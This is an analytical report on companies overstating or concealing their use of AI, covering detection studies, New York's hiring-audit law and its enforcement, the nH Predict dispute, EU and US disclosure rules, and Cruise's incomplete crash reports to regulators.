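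The correction can be no more accurate than the annotations, some of which Karasan revised with the help of another AI system. The number of statements also differs from the number of AI systems in use, because a company can describe the same system several times.

### Detecting AI washing automatically

A regulator cannot read every filing, so software that finds likely AI washing could save a lot of work. Wen and Guo report that their detection system for Chinese companies achieved an F1 score of 0.882 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the system finds.

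The score depends on correct labels in the examples used to train and test the system. Wen and Guo first used a rule to pick out companies in the top quarter of their industry for AI talk and the bottom quarter for AI investment. Former regulators, analysts and academics then reviewed 8,000 observations, and the researchers compared the labels with violations confirmed by China's securities regulator.

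In the first step, the rule picked out 21,847 of 88,412 observations, or 24.7%. For it to pick out that many, almost all the companies in the top quarter for talk would also have to be among those investing least. If talk and investment were unrelated, as the same researchers found in their other study of China, the rule would pick out only about 6%. Either the rule worked differently from the description or something is wrong with the data.

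Experts also cannot have checked all the labels. The final data set contains 10,972 cases of washing, so at least 2,972 of them did not come from the experts' review.

The system can also partly learn the rule used to label its examples, because the labels were initially based on low AI investment and the system receives data on patents, hiring and research spending. Adding these data raised the F1 score from 0.818 to 0.882, but some of that gain may come from the overlap between the data and the labelling rule.

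The most independent test used 1,247 confirmed violations, and the system found 89.1% of them. That would be useful if the system rarely accused honest companies. Wen and Guo report a precision of 81.2% in this test, but precision would have to be 100% because the test set included no honest companies to accuse. Regulators would need a test that includes both honest companies and violators before relying on the system.

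Wen and Guo's other study has a similar problem. Its measure of AI talk multiplies the frequency of AI terms by a vision model's rating of how exaggerated a company's slides are, so a company gets a high score only if the model rates its slides as exaggerated. This score's failure to predict investment is less surprising than the same failure would be for a simple count of AI terms.

### What the measures miss

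Staff data make companies that buy AI look worse than they are. Suppose a supermarket rents a system that forecasts demand, uses it in every shop and says so in its annual report. If it has no AI specialists, Ju's method would probably count it as an AI washer. Ju tried to address this by using AI patents instead of staff, and found that competition had a similar effect. But a company that buys its AI is unlikely to have patents for it either. The problem probably grows as more companies rent models instead of building them.

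Ju counts only employees in the United States, so a company with its AI team in India could appear to have no AI staff. Employees may also exaggerate their skills. Ju points out that this would make washing harder to find, because the company would appear to have more AI staff than it does. The same exaggeration could make an honest company look like a husher.

A mismatch between a company's statements and its actions does not show that it intended to mislead. The company may have announced a project and then failed to recruit engineers, or its managers may have believed an overexcited supplier. Ju suggests using surveys and case studies to investigate managers' motives.

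The measures can also make a dishonest company look honest. Nate had hired data scientists, so a staff count might have supported its founder's disputed claims if the company had been listed. The case against him cites internal messages and automation rates, which do not appear in filings or CVs.

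## What shows that organisations play down their use of AI?

The evidence that organisations play down their use of AI is mostly indirect. A missing notice or an oddly careful statement may be a sign of it, but either can have an innocent explanation. Ju's scores can identify companies that say less about AI than their staffing would suggest, but they do not explain why. The best-documented case involves a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of certain hiring software. Few employers in the main study of the law had published an audit, and nobody knows how many were required to.

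### Ways of understating AI use

An organisation can play down its AI without making a false statement. The table uses an invented employer whose software ranks job applicants.

| Method | What the employer says | When it would be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the system a "tool" or "rules" | "Recruiters use a screening tool that applies our hiring rules." | The software follows fixed rules, such as rejecting drivers without a licence. |
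| Saying that a person decides | "A recruiter makes every hiring decision." | Recruiters read each application and often depart from the ranking. |
| Choosing a narrow definition | "We do not use generative AI to assess applicants." | Someone had asked specifically about generative AI. |
| Leaving disclosure to a supplier | "Please ask our software provider how its product works." | The employer does not know whether the product contains AI. |
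| Saying nothing | The job advertisement does not mention software. | No law requires a notice, and no applicant has asked. |

An outsider who sees only the middle column cannot tell whether the employer is hushing, because that depends on how the software works and how recruiters use it. The employer knows both much better than anyone else.

### How New York's hiring law works

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, New York's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of the law's early effects, calls it the first in the world to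 require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. US employers often use 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb minimum, because a lower ratio can prompt an investigation under federal discrimination law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

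The law applies only if software based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer must do at least one of the following with the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output:

- rely on it alone;
- give it more weight than any other criterion;
- use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

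The law can therefore cover a piece of software at one employer but not at another. Suppose two employers rate applicants out of 100, using a model's score, an interview and a written test, and reject anyone whose weighted average is below 60. The first gives the model a weight of 40% and the other two 30% each. The second weights all three equally. An applicant who gets 20 from the model and 70 on both other parts averages 50 at the first employer and about 53 at the second, so both reject her. Both would have accepted her if the model had also given her 70, so its score decided the result in each case. But the second employer can argue that it needs no audit because the model's score counted for no more than the interview.

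Employers make this judgement themselves. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls their discretion "unfettered", and *Null Compliance* notes that the law provides no formal way to challenge their conclusion. The city keeps no central register of audits, so an applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot look one up elsewhere.

Most employers that use these tools rent them, but the law places its duties on the employer, not the supplier. The employer and the auditor it hires may have no access to the model or its training data. "Ask our software provider" is therefore a more reasonable answer than it sounds, although the applicant learns nothing from it.

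Other states' laws cover more uses of AI. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI for certain employment purposes, including when the AI is a feature of a larger software product. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, will require notice when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. The second employer in the example would probably have to disclose its model under either law, though employers in Connecticut will have to judge what counts as substantial.

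### 18 audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched as determined job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

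| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that met the law's requirements as the researchers understood them. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but the researchers did not know how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covered, so the low number does not establish mass evasion. The 18 employers that posted an audit would represent about 90% compliance if 5% of the 391 used such a tool (about 20 employers), but only about 9% if half did (about 196).

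The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document breaks the law. It gives seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
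- It has an audit but has decided that publishing it is too risky.
- It sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where they are hard to find.

Only the fifth explanation clearly describes an employer that hides something it knows it should publish. The third could be an honest reading of the rules or a convenient one. The sixth explains missing notices but not missing audits. The students could not have seen such notices because they did not apply for jobs.

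Badly organised websites, rather than deliberate hiding, probably account for some of the gap. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 pages in search of a notice or 19 in search of an audit. Some employers put the documents in a website's footer, others among privacy notices and diversity statements. The emails to employers turned up two more audits.

The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, plus some well-known internship providers and some employers that had already published audits. Including this last group would raise the apparent compliance rate. Employers that hire mostly for warehouses or shops may use different tools and disclose more or less about them.

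### What employers said about themselves

Employers' replies give some idea of which explanations matter most. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have had no hiring software of this kind, or had some and judged it to be outside the rules. These possibilities have very different implications for hushing, but the published count combines them. Employers with something to hide also had good reason not to reply.

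One employer said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York because of the law. That is an honest way to avoid an audit, but an applicant searching its website could not distinguish this employer from one that used such tools without disclosing it.

Several statements that the students first took for notices of AI use were denials. Some employers said they did not use automated decision tools, while others said they did not rely on them "solely". The second claim leaves open whether the law applies, because a tool can be one of several factors and still influence the decision most. An employer might write "solely" to appear exempt, or because it had misread the rules.

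Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that it did not consider the tool an automated employment decision tool. The employer disclosed more than it thought it had to, so accusing it of hushing is hard. Its lawyers may have added the disclaimer as a precaution, since an employer that accepts the label once may find it harder to reject later.

### Audits that employers paid for but did not publish

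The strongest evidence of deliberate concealment comes from interviews with auditors in a companion study by Groves and colleagues. Several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Confusion over definitions cannot easily explain that decision, because these employers knew about the law and had the results.

An employer with a poor result has a financial reason to keep it private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation. If publishing an impact ratio of 0.7 created a 20% chance of a discrimination case costing $5 million, the expected cost of publishing would be $1 million, nearly twice the maximum fine for a year. If the chance of being fined were only 5%, the expected cost of not publishing would be about $27,000. The $5 million and both probabilities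 are invented, but the law does create this conflict, because it requires employers to publish figures that others can use against them and sets a comparatively small penalty for not doing so.

The audits that employers did publish were mostly favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. One would expect this difference if employers published good results and withheld bad ones.

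The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because one counts ratios and the other counts tools. The researchers found 13 different audit reports, with an average of about 30 ratios in each. A tool misses the threshold if even one of its ratios is low, so the nine low ratios could come from anywhere between one and nine of the reports. If they came from nine, most of the published tools would also have missed the threshold. Employers can also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, as they did for a fifth of the ratios. This rule avoids unreliable results from very small groups, but it also removes some of the ratios most likely to be extreme.

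One employer took down its audit before the study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer may have removed the audit because of those results, or because it had stopped using the tool in New York. It did not answer the researchers' questions.

The auditors' testimony also has limits. They did not name their clients, and *Null Compliance* does not report how many clients withheld an audit. Auditing firms would also gain business from stricter enforcement. Still, their accounts show that some employers deliberately withheld audits. Several firms reported this, although it is awkward for an auditor to admit that a client bought an audit and hid it.

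### What the State Comptroller found

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, could have investigated what the students could not. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

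The agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a perfect helpline would probably have received few complaints, because applicants rarely know that software has ranked them, let alone how much weight a recruiter gave the ranking.

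The agency also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning, for example, the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and where companies had posted the results. DLA Piper says the agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

This comparison shows that the agency missed faults in published audits, but it cannot show how many employers hid their use of AI. All 32 companies had already published an audit, which put them among the most open employers in the city. The agency had found their names in work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group. A company that used a covered tool but published nothing would not have been on the list.

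The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had seldom looked beyond complaints and published audits. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, although these recommendations were the most likely to uncover employers that said nothing. The agency said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

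*Null Compliance* said the agency did not investigate proactively because the law gave it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that offers bias audits, say the law allows proactive enforcement but the agency rarely used it. If they are right, the city could find more hidden AI use without changing the law.

The agency's leadership and budget have changed since the review. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau under Lina Khan, has been commissioner for ten months and has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Most of the other priorities the firm names concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so it is unclear how much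 attention the hiring law will get. In August 2026 Cunningham and Witt were still warning employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for safety.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires the city's technology department to study how algorithms affect the hiring and daily work of city employees. The study covers "algorithmic tools" as well as automated employment decision tools, so it might find systems that fall outside the city's hiring law, Local Law 144. It will not show what private employers use, and the new law does not change the definition in Local Law 144.

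### The dispute over nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, is also about when software counts as making a decision. Policyholders say the algorithm in effect denied them care, while the insurer's sister company Optum says physicians decided. The latest reported ruling orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents but does not settle which account is right.

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite UnitedHealth as an example of a company denying its use of AI. They note that it acquired naviHealth, a company known for its predictive software, nH Predict, while denying that it used algorithms in decisions about cover. But the acquisition does not show how claims staff used the software. The researchers say only that it "seems plausible" that the insurer's statements diverged from reality.

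Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing home, and a doctor then ends the insurer's payments on day 14. The insurer's description would be fair if the doctor had examined the patient and reached that date independently, but it would be literally true and very misleading if the doctor had approved the model's date without reading the file.

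Internal records could help to distinguish the two. The records could show whether doctors followed the medical notes or the model when the notes pointed to a longer stay. Evidence that doctors usually agreed with the model would not be enough, because a careful doctor should often agree with an accurate model. Records of how long doctors spent on each file, or of managers discouraging them from departing from the prediction, would also be useful. None of this evidence appears in a plan document or a press statement, so a patient could not have discovered it without a lawsuit.

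The case is therefore good evidence that a company and its customers can describe the same system in incompatible ways, but it does not yet show that UnitedHealth hid anything. Optum may have said that nH Predict is not generative AI to make the software sound less like AI, or to correct people who had confused it with a chatbot.

### Self-assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act also lets companies judge whether its strictest rules apply to their AI, but as adopted in 2024 it requires them to leave a record. The Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment. A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, can exempt a system on that list if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. Software that sorts CVs into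 folders by file type could qualify. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, which rules out much of the software that scores job applicants.

Under the 2024 text, a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. An outsider could then see the claim and question whether the provider qualified. In New York, there is no such entry when an employer decides that the hiring law does not apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for exempted systems while keeping the documentation duty. The authorities could still ask for a provider's reasoning, but the public would have no list of exempted systems.

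A register would not solve the whole problem. A provider would have no reason to register a product that it did not consider to be AI, or did not think belonged on the high-risk list. The entry would also describe only the provider's intended use, and an employer might rely on the system far more heavily than the provider expected.

### How much is deliberate?

Some organisations deliberately play down their use of AI, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate how common this is. The clearest examples are the New York employers that bought audits and withheld them. Even if a dozen of the 391 employers in *Null Compliance* had done this, they would account for only about 3% of the 373 missing audits.

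Definitions probably explain more of employers' silence about tools they do use. Under the city's rules, an employer can use a model every day and conclude in good faith that it has nothing to publish. An employer that wants to avoid an audit can easily do so by lowering the weight of the model's score until it no longer exceeds that of the interview. The second employer is exploiting the rules, but both can truthfully tell an applicant that the law does not apply. Many of the 23 employers that said so may also have had no AI to disclose.

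Ignorance is the hardest part to measure, because an organisation that does not know it uses AI cannot report it in a survey. Employers that rent software may not know that it contains AI, and managers may not know that their staff use it. A recruiter might paste applications into a chatbot to summarise them, and tell nobody because the employer has banned it or because colleagues might think less of the work. In experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI, which suggests that the fear of being judged is reasonable. If the employer says that it does not use AI in hiring, the statement is false, but the person who wrote it may believe it.

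## When is it unlawful to conceal the use of AI?

A company that falsely denies using AI can break the same laws as one that falsely claims to use it, because a court can check either statement against the facts. Saying nothing is usually lawful unless a specific rule requires disclosure or the omission makes another of the company's statements misleading. By December 2026, disclosure rules covered chatbots, synthetic media and some decisions about people, but neither the US nor the EU had a general duty to disclose the use of AI.

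### Silence towards investors

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that shareholders cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's anti-fraud rule that covers false and misleading statements. The case did not involve AI. Macquarie owned storage terminals for liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contains almost 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had booked less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell about 41%.

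Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to report known trends likely to affect their revenue. The Court held unanimously that an omission that breaks Item 303 supports a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company said misleading. It compared a pure omission to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying only that he had dessert.

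Suppose an AI model decides 90% of applications at a listed insurer and staff decide the rest. The model badly underestimates flood risk, the insurer announces heavy losses, and shareholders sue because they had not known about the model. Their chances of winning depend on what the insurer had told them.

| What the insurer told investors | Type of statement | Can shareholders sue under Rule 10b-5(b)? |
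|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how it assesses applications | Pure omission | No |
| "Our expert human reviewers assess applications" | Half-truth | Yes, if they can also show that the missing fact was material and that the insurer had scienter |
| "We do not use AI to assess applications" | False statement | Yes, on the same conditions |

The second statement is literally accurate because the expert reviewers exist, but it misleads readers, who will assume that the reviewers make most of the decisions. Who assesses the applications is a matter of fact, even if the insurer could dismiss the word "expert" as puffery. The statement would be harder to challenge if it said that experts "oversee" the underwriting, since someone who checks the model once a year arguably does that.

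The insurer could still face legal action for staying silent. If it knew that regulators were about to restrict such models and that this would probably reduce its revenue, Item 303 might require it to report the trend, and the SEC could take action if it did not. Investors could also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the insurer left a required fact out of its registration statement, the document a company files before offering shares to the public. The Court did not decide whether the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit deceptive schemes cover pure omissions, so shareholders could still argue that an elaborate effort to hide a model was such a scheme.

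A company that describes its AI fully to a regulator but only in part to investors could face claims from shareholders, as a lawsuit over a driverless car suggests. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes an accident in October 2023 in which a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The public learned the full account only after California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025 a federal court compared the company's public statements with the regulatory record and allowed key claims by shareholders to proceed. The ruling was not a finding of fraud, and Cruise had never hidden that software was driving.

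### Duties to tell people about AI

Securities law does nothing for an applicant whom the insurer's model rejects. Other laws give some customers and applicants a right to know.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot, unless this is obvious, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains. Synthetic text, images, audio and video must also carry marks that software can detect. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that organisations must tell people when AI is used to recognise their emotions or categorise them by biometric traits, with exceptions for fighting crime. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

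Article 50 does little for people affected by AI they never encounter. Its rules on chatbots and deepfakes don't help job applicants, for example, when an employer uses software to rank their CVs. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses, which include recruitment, were due to apply on the same day, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me* reports that EU lawmakers postponed most of them.

Colorado's new law deals more directly with decisions in which the use of AI is hidden. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as one about a job or a place in education. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, a company must give notice before it uses the tool, and again within 30 days if the tool materially influences an unfavourable decision. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review where this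 is commercially reasonable.

The law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the earlier act would have required companies to take steps against discrimination, and that a federal court temporarily blocked it in April 2026. The state passed the replacement the following month, but a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

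| Law | What companies must disclose | Status in early December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots, synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | In force; the extra time for older systems to mark content ended on 2 December | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Information about uses such as recruitment, among other duties | Mostly postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | None until the rules apply |
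| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tools that materially influence important decisions | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general only |
| Utah HB 452 | That a mental-health chatbot is not a person | In force | State consumer-protection law |
| Washington HB 1170 | The origin of AI-made images, audio and video from widely used systems | Due to start on 1 February 2027 | State attorney general |

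If a violation can be fixed, Colorado gives the company 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue. Knowing and repeated violations don't qualify for this grace period. Deliberate concealment is therefore riskier than an oversight, if the attorney general can prove that the company acted knowingly.

Employers must also follow the hiring laws described earlier, which are in force in Illinois and New York City but not yet in Connecticut. Lenders have a duty to explain their decisions, and Pao and colleagues note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, expects those that use AI to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender could meet that duty by citing a short credit history without mentioning the model that weighed it.

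### False statements about the most powerful models

California and New York have gone further with frontier developers, which both states define as companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

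Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and they may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. The ban covers more than statements to regulators, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely but carelessly denies a risk would not be exempt, although the same mistake might not amount to scienter in a shareholder suit.

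Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the ban without facing a fine under this law. A California State Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while considering the bill.

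New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) has the same ban and exemption. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, and the state can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in it.

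An earlier version of the act, as described by the National Law Review, prohibited developers from knowingly making false or misleading statements "or omissions" in the documents it required. The amended ban mentions neither knowledge nor omissions. It therefore covers careless falsehoods and half-truths, but a developer that omits information without misleading anyone would break the act only if another provision required that information.

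Both laws also address one form of hidden AI use, in which a developer runs a powerful model internally long before the public hears of it. Large developers must regularly summarize for the state any assessments they make of the catastrophic risks from such use. These summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so officials may learn about a model that customers and investors do not know exists.

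### Enforcement so far

Cases that accuse a company of concealing its use of AI appear to be rare. None of the SEC and FTC cases described earlier makes that accusation, although the SEC's enforcement director says his staff are looking for inadequate disclosure. The closest example is the private lawsuit against UnitedHealth, in which policyholders rely on what their plan documents said about who would make coverage decisions. A promise that a clinician will make the decision can restrict a company's use of AI even where no law requires the company to disclose that use.

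The biggest recent case about openness in AI concerns safety, not hiding the use of AI. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case could influence what developers say about their precautions.

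The lack of cases is weak evidence that companies rarely conceal AI, because several of the duties are only months old or have not started, and people who do not know that software judged them have no reason to complain. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the state's new law on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

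### Should companies have a general duty to disclose AI?

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla treat denying the use of AI and overstating it as two forms of the same deception. They list four questions that the FTC asks about companies' AI claims: whether a company exaggerates what its AI can do, promises that its AI product outperforms one without AI, knows the risks, and uses AI at all. None of the four covers a company that uses AI but denies it.

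Treating false denials of AI use the same as false claims of it would require little new law, because existing bans on deception already cover false denials that matter to customers. Customers in the researchers' experiment cared whether their insurer used AI, which suggests that such a denial can be material. Silence is a harder problem, and the best argument for requiring companies to disclose their use of AI is that other rights depend on it. For example, an applicant in Colorado cannot ask for a human review without knowing that software took part in the decision.

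A notice that every company gives is less useful. If 95 of 100 insurers use AI and all 95 say so, a customer learns almost nothing about any of them and will probably stop reading. Prajod's small experiment is some evidence against this, because even a one-line disclosure led people to check a news article's sources more often. But the participants read only a few articles, and they might have ignored the same line after seeing it every day for a year.

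Taken literally, a broad duty to disclose could also penalise harmless uses, such as an employer running a spell-checker on a rejection letter. Since people tend to trust work less when they learn AI was involved, a compulsory notice could lose a company customers even if its AI did the job as well as a person. Colorado limits this problem by covering only tools that materially influence important decisions, but this gives companies a reason to argue that their tools do not. Its earlier act drew wider objections, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared it would lead companies to avoid the state.

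The risk to trade secrets depends on how much detail a law requires. Rivals learn little from a statement that a model helps assess loan applications, but they could learn much more from a description of its training data. California requires developers of generative AI to publish such descriptions. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend that law, reasoning that consumers could use the descriptions to judge a model's quality. xAI is appealing. The frontier laws let developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years.

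Bans on false statements may encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that California's ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers must still publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they can stop discussing the subject anywhere else. Companies may also become vaguer. In the Cruise case, the court let shareholders challenge the term "Level 4 autonomy", which has an industry definition, but not "fully driverless", which it thought investors would take to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public.

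The case for requiring companies to disclose their use of AI is strongest where people can act on the information. For example, rejected job applicants who know that an employer used AI to screen applications can ask a recruiter to look again. The case is weaker when a retailer uses AI to forecast sales, because shoppers can do very little with that information.

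## How do these incentives distort reports of AI incidents?

The number of AI incidents on public record depends on how often companies' AI fails, how hard they look for failures, and how willing they are to report them. A company that has exaggerated its AI, or denied using any, has an extra reason not to look or report. The clearest case is Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, which left the worst part of a crash out of its reports to the US government. The evidence for a wider pattern is much weaker.

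### From event to public record

An incident goes through five steps before it appears in official figures:

1. Something goes wrong.
2. Someone notices.
3. Someone works out that AI contributed.
4. The company reports it.
5. The regulator publishes it.

An incident can be lost at any step after the first. Databases that collect news stories avoid the last two steps, but a journalist still has to hear about the incident.

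Suppose two firms each have 100 AI incidents in a year. For simplicity, assume that both recognise AI's role in every incident they detect, and that the regulator publishes every report.

| | Careful firm | Less careful firm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| Reported and published | 72 (90% of those detected) | 10 (20% of those detected) |

The two firms are equally dangerous, but the careful one appears to have seven times as many incidents as its rival. It would have to cut its actual incidents from 100 to about 14 to publish as few.

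The less careful firm also has little incentive to look harder for incidents. If it detected 80% of its incidents and still reported a fifth of them, its published total would rise from 10 to 16. It would know about 30 more problems that it could fix, but customers would see only the higher total.

Outsiders could correct a firm's reported incident count if they knew what share of incidents the firm detects and what share of those it reports. The firm knows what share it reports, but even it can't be sure what share it detects, because it can't count the incidents it missed.

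### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

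The dragging was the most important part of the crash for judging the AI, because few people would have driven on with the woman under the car. The two collisions were weaker evidence against the AI, since a human driver had caused the first, and a careful person driving the second car might also have hit someone thrown in front of it.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. The table combines the Justice Department's account with a later court ruling, *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025, on FindLaw), which summarises shareholders' allegations about the company's other statements.

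| Audience | When | What Cruise told them |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, by video call | Morning of 3 October | The spoken summary left out the dragging. Employees tried to show a video of it, but that part did not play. |
| NHTSA, in a one-day report | Afternoon of 3 October | The written account left out the dragging, although Cruise sent the full video the same day. |
| News media | 3 October | The car had come to a complete stop after the impact. The video that Cruise shared ended before the dragging. |
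| California's motor-vehicle department | Before 24 October | Cruise withheld information and so misled the department, according to an administrative ruling that the shareholders cite. |
| NHTSA, in a ten-day report | About 12 October | Cruise did not correct its earlier account. |
| The public | 24 October | The car had pulled the pedestrian forward about 20 feet. |

The one-day report had to include "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so an unclear rule does not explain the omission. NHTSA had the full video from the first day and could have noticed that the written report did not match the video.

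Because of Cruise's omission, someone who read only the written account would probably have blamed the human driver for nearly all of the harm. The omission would not have changed a simple count of crashes, because the company did report the crash.

On 6 October, *Forbes* reported a local politician's allegation that the Cruise robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise did not confirm this and said it had shared all pertinent information with regulators and investigators. It acknowledged the dragging 18 days later.

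### What the omission cost

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for submitting incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). That November, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence its investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The U.S. Department of Justice deferred prosecution for three years, provided the company cooperated, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

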